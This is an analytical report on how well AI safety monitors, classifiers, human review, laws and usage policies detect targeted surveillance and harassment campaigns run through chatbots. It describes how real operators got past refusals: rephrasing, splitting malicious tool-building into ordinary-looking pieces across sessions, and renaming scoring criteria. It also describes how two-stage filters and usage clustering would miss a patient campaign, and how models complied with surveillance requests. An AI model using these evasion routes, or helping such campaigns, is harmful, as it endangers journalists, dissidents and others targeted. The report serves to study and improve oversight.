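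| System | Type | Detection rate, all harmful requests | Detection rate, harassment and discrimination | Detection rate, privacy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 87% | 97% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 79% | 100% | 80% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76% | 97% | 67% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86% | 100% | 93% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 67% | 50% | 53% | 10.1% |
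| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0.6% |

The paper's summary table seems to swap the labels for plainly worded and disguised requests. The overall detection rates above match the paper's breakdown by category.

The general models usually did better than the specialised monitors. The best specialised monitor, NeMo, is itself built on a general model, GPT-3.5. Some specialised monitors mainly recognised known tricks for getting around a chatbot's rules, so they missed harmful requests that used no trick. All the systems date from early 2025 or before, and today's models would probably score higher.

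The false positive rates come from harmless requests that are very easy to classify, such as a question about whether the chatbot has heard of the word "schadenfreude". The researchers collected 330 borderline requests but left them out of the main score because people disagree about how a monitor should treat them. A student's questions about an exiled reporter would probably cause more false alarms than a question about vocabulary. Even on the easy cases, GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% is 15 times the 0.1% assumed in the earlier worked example.

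### Surveillance and harassment in the test items

Sixty of the 330 harmful requests in BELLS (18%) fall under harassment or privacy. One privacy request is for ways to track someone's location secretly. None of the published examples includes a named target. The researchers keep the full set private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't count how many requests include one.

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) found that earlier benchmarks had little on surveillance and human rights violations. Their benchmark, *SocialHarmBench*, has 585 requests about political and social harm, 98 of them (17%) on surveillance. One of the surveillance requests is for AI systems that create fake online personas to infiltrate political groups. The researchers tested whether models would comply with the requests, not whether a monitor would notice them. By their measure, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the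 surveillance requests, GPT-4o with 16% and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with 36%.

Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out requests that could be innocent or malicious. That makes the results easier to score, but it excludes nearly everything the newspaper's operator asks for, such as translating a podcast.

Some requests in a newer study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, are closer to what such an operator might need. Hussain and Vincent (2026) wrote 110 requests about surveillance, 17 of which (15%) concerned individuals, such as building a profile from a name and a city or working out a home address from social media posts. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests (60%). In one case it explained how to combine public records and social media to find a person's likely addresses and daily routine.

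Hussain and Vincent read every ChatGPT answer and judged whether it had helped with the request, then had two AI models make the same judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human verdict 94% to 95% of the time and GPT-5 85% to 93%, depending on the instructions. So a model can usually recognise help with surveillance when it sees both the request and the answer. But all 110 requests were about surveillance, so the study doesn't measure how often the same models would flag legitimate requests, such as those from a genealogist or a reporter checking a source.

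Targeting of individuals does therefore appear in these tests. But in nearly all the published examples, the request itself gives the purpose away.

### Judging conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads more of a user's activity might detect a purpose that no single request reveals. Pramod and colleagues tested this with 582 simulated conversations in which a user divided a harmful task into 3 to 13 ordinary-looking requests. A monitor that read only the AI's current message caught 78% of these conversations, while one that read the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%. Both could flag up to 10% of innocent conversations.

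The monitors often flagged a conversation before the AI had done anything harmful, usually over a preparatory step. Even the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag during the harmful part of the task in only half of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count an early flag as a failure because it interrupts work that may be innocent. The newspaper's staff would welcome an early flag, but the operator is hardest to distinguish from a student during the preparatory steps.

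They also count it as a false alarm when a monitor flags a conversation in which the AI refused as soon as the request became harmful. Most of the monitors they tested for this flagged 28% to 48% of such conversations. Counting these flags as false alarms makes sense if the aim is to stop the AI from causing harm, but a company looking for a stalker would still want to know about the request.

Campaigns also extend over many conversations. *Magnet* compared three ways of judging an account, using 336 test cases that combined simulated attacks with real ChatGPT conversations:

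- **Each session separately.** The monitor detected 45% of attacks, with a precision of 96%.
- **The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions.** Detection rose to 72%, with a precision of 94.5%.
- **A running tally.** A model checked each session for components of a known harmful project, such as a fake login page, and recorded every component the account had obtained. Detection rose to 75%, with a precision of about 95%.

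Most of the improvement therefore came from looking at the account as a whole, and how this was done mattered less. However, the simulated attackers pursued only two projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, and experts had listed the components of each in advance. A similar list for a campaign against a reporter could include a home address, relatives' names, a daily routine and a believable pretext for making contact. But a biographer might also collect the first three, and a press officer might look for the fourth. Counting how many items each account matched would still help reviewers decide which accounts to read first, but its precision would probably be far below 95%.

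More context can also reduce false alarms. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a model on 14 innocent activity logs written to resemble attacks. The model raised false alarms on nine logs when it judged each session separately, perhaps because every session gave it another chance to make a mistake. It raised them on seven when it read the complete log, and on three when it read a selection of up to 50 important messages. This suggests that selecting important messages can work better than reading everything, but a difference of four logs could easily be luck.

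Reading more text also takes more computing power. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message will read 5,050 messages over a 100-message conversation instead of 100, unless it can reuse its earlier work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that a classifier that read each answer together with the question used about 50% more computing power than an older system that examined them separately. The researchers then had a less compute-intensive classifier screen all the traffic and pass about 10% of it to a more intensive one. Together with newer models and other improvements, this cut the computing power needed to less than a fifth. A later version, which reused calculations the chatbot had already made, needed one-fortieth as much as the first and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

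Anthropic's researchers built this system to find requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these figures don't measure how well it would detect stalking or surveillance. The two-stage design could also work badly against a targeted campaign. It saves money because the cheap classifier discards most traffic, but if the newspaper's operator sends ten requests a day that look ordinary, the cheap classifier will discard those too and the better one will never check them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar compromise on social media, where checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive. Platforms typically reserve such models for cases that smaller ones can't settle, but a person or system first has to flag a case as unclear.

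### People who look for rare things

A person often makes the final decision about a flagged account, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

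In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how serious the tendency to miss rare targets was. They found that people who had got used to answering "no" often pressed the button too quickly, realised their mistake and could correct it if the experiment let them. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let volunteers correct their answers in a more realistic search of X-rayed luggage, the volunteers still missed many rare targets.

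In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say they have found one, but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Several remedies failed. The one that worked was interrupting the search with short periods of practice in which targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they were right.

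Experts also show the effect at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough over nine months that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

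Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the effect in email security, which is closer to the work of reviewers at an AI company. In *Hacking the Human*, each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock point out the paradox that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the worse people become at noticing the ones that get through.

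Reviewers who read mostly false alarms are in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers. With the looser threshold in the earlier example, fewer than one flagged account in 100 belonged to a real campaign. If reviewers missed 30% of the 900 campaigns the classifier caught, as the volunteers did at a similar prevalence, they would dismiss 270 of them. The true figure could be quite different, because a reviewer may spend ten minutes reading an account, whereas the volunteers glanced at pictures. But a reviewer who has dismissed flags on 100 students' accounts in a row has good reason to expect the next account to be a student's too, and little in an operator's account would change that expectation.

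People also disagree about harmful text when it isn't rare. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, gave human annotators and language models the same detailed rules for classifying 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. Three people disagreed on 4% of the conversations when judging whether the user intended harassment, and on 30% when judging intent to commit non-violent crime. Three models disagreed on 4% and 8%, respectively. The harassment rules run to more than 300 lines, which Berlin and Swanda argue is more than anyone can keep in mind while reading.

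The annotators also tended to flag alarming language that the rules told them to leave alone, such as death threats with no identifiable target. A reviewer with the same habit might flag death threats written for a novel and miss a politely worded dossier on a real reporter.

A language model that reviews each account in a fresh session has no record of earlier false alarms, so it might avoid the prevalence effect. But models can agree and still be wrong, and none of these experiments tested them on a long series of accounts in which real campaigns were rare.

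### Planting mock campaigns in real traffic

These tests don't show how often safeguards miss targeted campaigns. A third of the plain requests in BELLS are harmful, and *Magnet* used a balanced set of attacks and innocent accounts, so misuse is far more common in both than in real traffic. Weighting the results can partly correct for this. In another test, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that an automatic system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it had classified as clearly harmless, then weighted the results to match how common each kind was in practice. But weighting can't reproduce the effect of rarity on a human reviewer. It also can't account for conversations that look neither suspicious nor clearly harmless, because they might never enter the sample.

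A threshold that works on test data may also fail in real use. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risks in chatbot conversations, warns that a classifier's probabilities depend on the data and may not carry over to real traffic. Reviewers usually check a classifier by reading some of the conversations it flagged, but this exposes users' private messages and would miss every campaign the classifier failed to flag.

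A better test would copy the mammogram study. A company could hire people to run, say, 50 mock campaigns over six months against volunteers or invented newspapers. The mock operators would sign up like anyone else, and the reviewers wouldn't know which accounts were theirs. The operators could base their requests on published cases, including the translations, polite emails and weekly reports that fill most of a real operator's day. Other testers would play students, biographers and press officers who needed much the same help, so that the company could measure false alarms on difficult cases.

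Adding fifty test accounts run by hired operators to 100 million others would leave real misuse as rare as before. Reviewers would follow up only the flags they already receive, so they would read no more private conversations than usual. The main weakness is that hired operators might be either more or less careful than real ones. For example, real operators have mixed up their own invented names, a mistake a professional tester might not think to make.

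No published study has done this for targeted campaigns on an AI service. *Magnet* comes closest in design. It places simulated attacks among real conversations and judges whole accounts, but its attackers were building weapons and phishing kits. Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms on real traffic, but measured detection separately, with testers who knew they were attacking a safeguard. Independent researchers can't run the full test alone because, as Mariaccia and colleagues found, they have no access to the companies' internal monitors.

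To learn whether safeguards systematically miss targeted campaigns, the company would also have to plant mock campaigns of mass abuse of similar severity. Suppose it ran 50 campaigns of each kind and detected 15 of the targeted ones and 40 of the mass ones. With so few campaigns, the true detection rate for targeted ones could be from about 19% to 44%, but the gap between the two rates would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The company should also record how long it took to detect each campaign.

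## What deployed safeguards and laws are set to catch

No outsider has measured how often AI companies' safeguards miss targeted campaigns. But companies and legislatures publish which harms they treat as serious, what users may not do, and which kinds of misuse they block automatically. These documents show what the safeguards were designed to catch.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers must report certain incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage "catastrophic risk".

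AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in an online collection, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

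- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has almost the same wording. The version New York enacted in December 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths, according to a comparison by the law firm DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

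The campaign against the exile newspaper fails every part of this test. The newspaper has twelve staff, so the campaign would stay below the threshold even if the government killed them all. Its likely harms are fear, exposure and the loss of sources, which are neither serious injuries nor property damage. Six months of emails are hardly a single incident, and a person supervises every request. Both laws also exclude risks from information that anyone could find in a similar form without an AI model. This exclusion would cover the reporters' published articles and perhaps their home addresses.

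The laws wouldn't necessarily apply even if a case had more victims. The surveillance platform in Mali covers about 25 million SIM cards, but building software for a government to watch people isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the laws cover. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they may not cover some of the open-weight models that operators run on their own computers.

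California and New York require developers to report any "critical safety incident". One death or injury can be enough, if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or from a loss of control over the model. Harm that a customer causes using an ordinary subscription meets neither condition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This duty also applies only to critical safety incidents, so neither law would require a company to refer a user to the police for threatening to kill a former girlfriend.

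Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. The newspaper's editor could report the campaign, but it wouldn't qualify, and the yearly summaries that both states plan to publish wouldn't include it. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

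### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same figures as the laws. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm". When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it described the older one as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

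| Text | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No number | No number |

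OpenAI's closest category to harassment is "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its examples of this risk are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. Deceiving one reporter in private doesn't fit these examples, because it isn't an attempt to sway the public.

OpenAI has also been unsure how to handle manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would address it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models after release. OpenAI's 2026 framework, written partly to comply with European rules, lists manipulation as a systemic risk but calls the company's approach "exploratory". It gives detailed risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it still leaves mainly to monitoring after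 release.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. OpenAI says it wants to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their severity, and that other safeguards cover many lesser harms. Testing a model before release also works best for dangers that depend on a rare ability, such as designing a pathogen. The newspaper's operator needs summaries, translations and polite emails, and no company would withhold a model for being good at those.

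So lowering the threshold from 50 people to ten would do little for the newspaper. The larger problem is that the legal duties apply only above the threshold. Both laws forbid developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Neither has a similar rule about safeguards against stalking or surveillance, although general consumer law might apply. Each company largely decides for itself how hard to look for such misuse.

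### What usage policies forbid

Companies forbid targeted campaigns. Anthropic prohibits "profiling, scoring, and building dossiers on activists, journalists, and political dissidents". Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies similar rules to AI agents, which can search and act on a user's behalf. These rules protect former partners as well as dissidents. Users may not have an agent track someone's online activity or movements without notice or consent, or build profiles of people based on sensitive characteristics.

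Anthropic's *Usage policy update* narrowed the company's rules on political content and simplified those on law enforcement, but kept its restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. OpenAI lists threats, intimidation and harassment among the uses it may prohibit.

The newspaper's operator therefore breaks Anthropic's rules as soon as they start compiling the file on the first reporter. The rules are hard to apply because they depend on purpose and consent, which users rarely mention in their requests. For example, the rules forbid summarising a reporter's articles for a dossier but allow it for a thesis, although the two requests may be identical.

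Operators sometimes reveal their purpose. Anthropic describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose members hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs while talking to Claude. The newspaper's operator is most likely to make this mistake in the Friday reports. A monitor that prioritized reports about named private people might therefore work better than one based on hostile language, but it would also flag many human resources departments.

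### Which harms have their own classifiers

Anthropic protects most heavily against chemical and biological weapons. It commits to running classifiers against them that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also hires testers to attack these defences, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and has investigators look for new methods of evasion. Its policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. The policy has no equivalent for individuals who want to ruin one person's life.

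Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions "real-time safeguards in select domains". These can block legitimate work, so researchers in some fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. The policy names two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Anthropic says that after banning an operator for surveillance, it often builds detections around that operator's habits or tracks what it calls the operator's digital signature. This should help catch the same people when they return, and perhaps others who work in the same way. A biological weapons classifier, by contrast, can block someone Anthropic has never seen before.

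Severity explains only part of this difference. Few people need instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, so a classifier can block requests for them without affecting many other users. One version of Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would still get 50,000 flags a day. But if the service only refuses those requests, nobody has to read the conversations, and most innocent users can rephrase the question or do without the answer.

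A classifier for targeted campaigns can't work like this. Blocking only insults and threats would miss the newspaper's operator, while blocking the translation of an interview with an exiled editor would also stop students, other journalists and the editor's own staff. A company therefore has to refer suspicious accounts to reviewers. A false positive rate of 0.05% is low for a system that only blocks requests, but could be far too high for one that sends every flag to a person.

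### What the number of bans can show

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken about 240 full-time staff, so automated systems probably made most of these decisions.

The total includes more than misuse, because Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it isn't offered. This makes the total a poor guide to targeted campaigns. The 16 accounts that Anthropic linked to Iranian surveillance units would have made up about one in 90,000 of the accounts banned in that half-year, so catching twice as many surveillance operations next year would hardly change the total.

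Figures on appeals have a different weakness because they exclude operators the company never noticed, who have no ban to appeal. Successful appeals show only how often the company admits to banning an innocent user.

A more useful report would count the accounts banned for targeting particular people. It would also include how long each account had been active and whether the company found it through its own systems or an outside complaint. OpenAI lists support tickets, external reporting forms and the press among the ways it might learn of a safety incident, so it may already have some of this information.

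### How summaries of usage hide small groups

Companies also study how people use their models, without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description of each cluster for analysts to read. Clio removes clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, because a rare topic could reveal who had raised it.

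This rule would hide any cluster whose conversations all came from the newspaper's operator. With a minimum of ten accounts, for example, a cluster titled "research on the staff of an exile newspaper" would be hidden if it contained only one subscriber's conversations, no matter how many conversations that subscriber had.

But Clio probably wouldn't create such a cluster. It would more likely put the podcast with other translations, the invented student's email with other interview requests, and the Friday report with other office documents. The operator's work would be included in the statistics but spread across several large, innocent groups. Lowering the minimum wouldn't solve this, because the tool would have to group everything one account had done, which would give up much of the privacy that Clio was meant to protect.

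Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that looks harmless in any one conversation. For example, a network of automated accounts was producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but Clio could detect this mass abuse because the accounts used similar prompts.

Clio might still help with targeted campaigns if many operators worked the same way. If enough officers at the Chinese state security bureau followed their colleague's manual for briefings on dissidents, the briefings could form a cluster large enough for Clio to show. Investigators could then look for the manual's template in individual accounts, including those of operators with only a few targets.

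### A scale that measures audiences

In 2020, Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale to help investigators quickly compare influence operations by how far their content has spread and decide which deserve the most attention. The scale uses spread because investigators can usually see it, whereas they can rarely prove that an operation changed anyone's mind.

| Category | What the operation achieves | Examples from AI companies |
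|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets |
| Two | Uses several platforms, or reaches several communities on one | Imitated Iranian activist; Malaysian election platform |
| Three | Reaches several communities on several platforms | Emirati dossiers; fake news in Bangladesh |
| Four | Spreads beyond social media, for example into the mainstream press | |
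| Five | Gets celebrities or other prominent people to spread its message | |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

A call for violence is enough to put a campaign in the scale's top category, regardless of its reach. A campaign against a few people could therefore be rated six if it called for attacks on them. But a false interview request, a dossier or a threat to expose someone's private life doesn't qualify unless it leads to concrete action that investigators can see.

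Company ratings can misrepresent the danger an operation poses to individuals. The Iranian exile network that impersonated a real activist also kept psychological profiles of people inside Iran. Anthropic rated the network Category Two because it distributed its propaganda through its own media and accounts on several platforms. It gave a higher rating, Category Three, to the Bangladeshi operation, which made fake news for rural viewers. The Iranian network was surely more dangerous to someone in Iran whose arrest history was in its files.

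Anthropic gave the Emirati operation a Three because it was active on several social media platforms, and explained that a higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. It did not cite the personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament in this explanation. OpenAI likewise gave a One to a cluster of accounts that had criticised American tariffs and harassed Chinese dissidents, because most of its posts drew little or no response.

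Companies don't always apply the scale consistently either. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three even though it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond a set of channels and accounts. It gave the Malaysian platform a Two based on a similar finding, that its content had appeared on several platforms without breaking out.

Anthropic's descriptions of its surveillance cases do not include a Breakout rating. That is sensible, since the scale was never meant for them, but it leaves the company without a published way to compare their severity. A better measure would record what happened to each target, such as whether a reporter stopped publishing or a source broke off contact, but an AI company could seldom find this out without asking the targets.

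### When monitoring endangers the people it should protect

Closer monitoring might catch more of these campaigns, but it would also flag many dissidents and reporters. Someone investigating a corrupt police chief may look up the chief's property, relatives and travel, then draft a careful message to a possible source. A campaign against a reporter involves much the same research. Read literally, Anthropic's rule against using agents to track people's movements without notice or consent would forbid using an agent to track a minister's private flights, which is ordinary investigative journalism.

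Technical signs of secrecy are no better at telling the two apart. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned for writing fake job offers to Americans used VPNs, but so do many dissidents in China. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian activist who uses Claude through a VPN breaks the same regional rule as the state's propagandists. The Malian surveillance platform flagged people who used VPNs or encryption, and a company that treated VPN use as suspicious would be doing the same. More specific evidence, such as the shared VPN exit point that Anthropic found in two of its Chinese surveillance cases, is safer to use.

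Reporters are among the users most likely to be flagged by mistake, and false alarms are also more dangerous for them than for most users. A reporter may have given the AI notes from an interview with someone who would go to prison if identified. If a classifier flags the account, an employee of the AI company may read that person's name.

Keeping a list of likely targets would make it possible to look more closely at anyone who researches them, but the list would also be valuable to the targets' enemies. A stolen list could have spared the Iranian surveillance unit the work of searching tweets for opposition accounts. Scrambling the names would give little protection, because a thief with a directory of known exiles could scramble those names in the same way and look for matches.

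If the AI became more cautious whenever a request mentioned someone on the list, an operator could work out who was on it without stealing it, by trying one name after another and seeing which ones changed the AI's behaviour. A list that included pseudonyms could confirm that an anonymous writer mattered. A list limited to famous dissidents would be safer to keep, but it would leave out the freelancers, sources and relatives who have the least protection.

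Defenders of closer monitoring can reply that a company could review an account only after a narrow trigger, such as a match between text in the account and a deceptive email that a target had submitted. This requires no list, and reviewers would read very few innocent conversations. However, it works only after a target has noticed the deception and reported it, and the operator could avoid a match by rewriting the email by hand. Reporting systems can also be abused. The operators who targeted Hui Bo, for example, claimed to have filed thousands of complaints. If a false complaint were enough to trigger a review, a government could use one to get an exiled editor's account reviewed or suspended.

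Human review is a second protection, because a person can judge whether a set of requests makes sense as journalism and overrule a classifier that has wrongly flagged a reporter as a spy. But the reviewer has to read private material. Reviewing conversations in Uyghur or Tibetan requires someone who knows the language, and in a small community that person may know the user or have relatives whom the same government can threaten. A company could replace each name with a label such as "Person A", which would hide the name but still let reviewers see when several requests concerned the same person. This would protect obscure people fairly well, but biographical details would quickly identify a well-known dissident.

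The company could also delete conversations after a short time, which would leave less for a thief or a court order to obtain. The cost is that evidence of a patient campaign builds up slowly. In the earlier example, 80 sessions over 16 weeks raised the probability that an account was running a campaign to 69%. If the company kept only the last four weeks, it would have 20 sessions. Six of them would contain research on a private individual, and the combined likelihood ratio would be

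3⁶ × (70/90)¹⁴ ≈ 22

At a base rate of one in 100,000, the probability would be about 0.02% and would stay near that level however long the campaign lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards, so the company evidently thinks retention affects what it can catch.

A company could delete the conversations and keep only a running score for each account. The score would preserve much of the statistical evidence, and a leak would not reveal any source's name. But a reviewer would have little to check the score against, and a reporter whose account scored high could no longer point to the conversations that explained it.

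## How safeguards performed in the known cases

Companies' policies show what their safeguards are meant to catch, and their case reports show some of what happened when real operators used the services. But the companies wrote these reports to describe threats, and left out much of what an auditor of the safeguards would want to know.

The table covers the cases closest to targeted campaigns. OpenAI described the first two in February 2026 and the third in June. The others come from Anthropic's September report. "Not stated" means that the company didn't give the information, so that entry under "Refused" doesn't show that the model agreed to everything.

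| Case | Refused | Complied | How found | How long active | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Plan against Japan's prime minister | Editing status reports | Not stated | At least two weeks | Not stated |
| Silver Lining Playbook | Not stated | Emails, public information, help installing face-swapping software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Li Ying and other commentators | Personal attacks on Li | Messages to a YouTuber, office work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
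| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation, fake personas in bulk | Profiles, translation, recruitment messages | Not stated | At least several days | Not stated |
| Religious leaders (GTG-14020) | Not stated | Dossiers, daily digests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Stability maintenance" (GTG-14021) | A weekly report, at first | List of ten people to "control", daily briefings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
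| Iranian units (GTG-34007) | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Iranian spying tools (GTG-30006) | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same work, in smaller pieces | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Imitated activist (GTG-84006) | Not stated | Impersonation, psychological profiles | Internal investigation | Not stated | Not stated |
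| Emirati dossiers (GTG-84002) | Not stated | Dossiers, testimony for others to deliver | Internal investigation | Not stated | Not stated |
| S2T pilot (GTG-54009) | Not stated | Sorting social media users by politics and location | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Malian platform (GTG-50027) | Not stated | Software engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Platform kept running |
| Central African radio station (GTG-04001) | Naming real people as militants | Propaganda, staff contracts and scoring | Outside tip | Not stated | Not stated |

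### What the models refused

In seven of the 13 cases, the model refused at least one request, usually one that made the purpose obvious. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's models also refused requests in an earlier malware case that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". That is a sensible rule for a general-purpose assistant, but every request from the operator targeting the exile newspaper has a legitimate application.

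Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the three Chinese "stability maintenance" cases. In one, the police academy user got past Claude's refusal by asking again. In another, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic says it is using both findings to develop new safeguards and train its models.

These failures probably need different remedies. A user who rephrases a refused request leaves evidence, and a company could send such accounts to a reviewer. If Claude never refuses, there is no such evidence, and the company has to recognize the misuse from a series of sessions that look ordinary.

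Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but one unit still had it analyse tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic's safeguards also let through many of the units' requests for surveillance software. The software may have mattered more, because refusing to profile someone denies the operator one file, while a finished tool for matching phone numbers to names can be used on thousands of people without Claude.

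Another Iranian operator, GTG-30006, was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, using free Claude accounts spread across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of the direct requests that were malicious on their face. That sounds reassuring, but an operator can keep trying. If each reworded attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the operator would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts:

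1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request will probably refuse a similar one. This operator also used a better method, dividing the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spreading them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently against this method.

Other operators reworded their requests but continued with the same task. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The same operator had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and continued the scoring. In Malaysia, Claude identified a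 fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording.

A refusal can still prevent serious harm. The people named as militants might have been arrested or killed if Claude had helped. But refusing the worst request doesn't stop the rest of the campaign. In the Syrian case, Claude declined to help the operator with covert interrogation, but it translated replies and advised on recruiting informants for several days.

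Some answers fall between refusal and compliance. A group of users whose language resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". OpenAI reports that the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The advice might have helped someone who already had the posts, but they could have found it in any database manual.

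### A refusal that didn't stop the operation

In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. But by the end of the month, the user had returned with a status report on the campaign.

Social media companies seem to have done more to hinder the campaign. OpenAI reports that, by the user's count, the companies took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. They could do this because the campaign depended on public posts from many accounts. They would not have the same opportunity against someone who sends private emails to twelve people.

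The case also suggests a reason not to ban every user at the first refusal. The user later came back and described the campaign, which is how OpenAI learned that it had gone ahead. If the company had closed the account in mid-October, it might never have seen the status report or been able to search for the hashtags the user mentioned. But OpenAI doesn't say when it first noticed the account, so there is no evidence that it kept the account open deliberately. Waiting to ban a user would be harder to defend if the user were threatening a former partner.

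The reports contain little about the other layers of defence. Neither company says whether a classifier flagged any of the accounts in the table before investigators looked at them, or whether a rate limit slowed any of the operators. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, though, content that its safeguards had automatically flagged, along with account data, helped investigators link a user to Chinese military research institutions.

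### How companies found the operators

In its September report, Anthropic explains how it found all nine influence operations it describes. It credits its own detections or investigations with finding seven and outside tips with the other two. It also describes ten surveillance operations, most of which are in the table, but doesn't say how it found any of them. The surveillance cases most resemble the campaign against the newspaper, so the most relevant evidence is missing.

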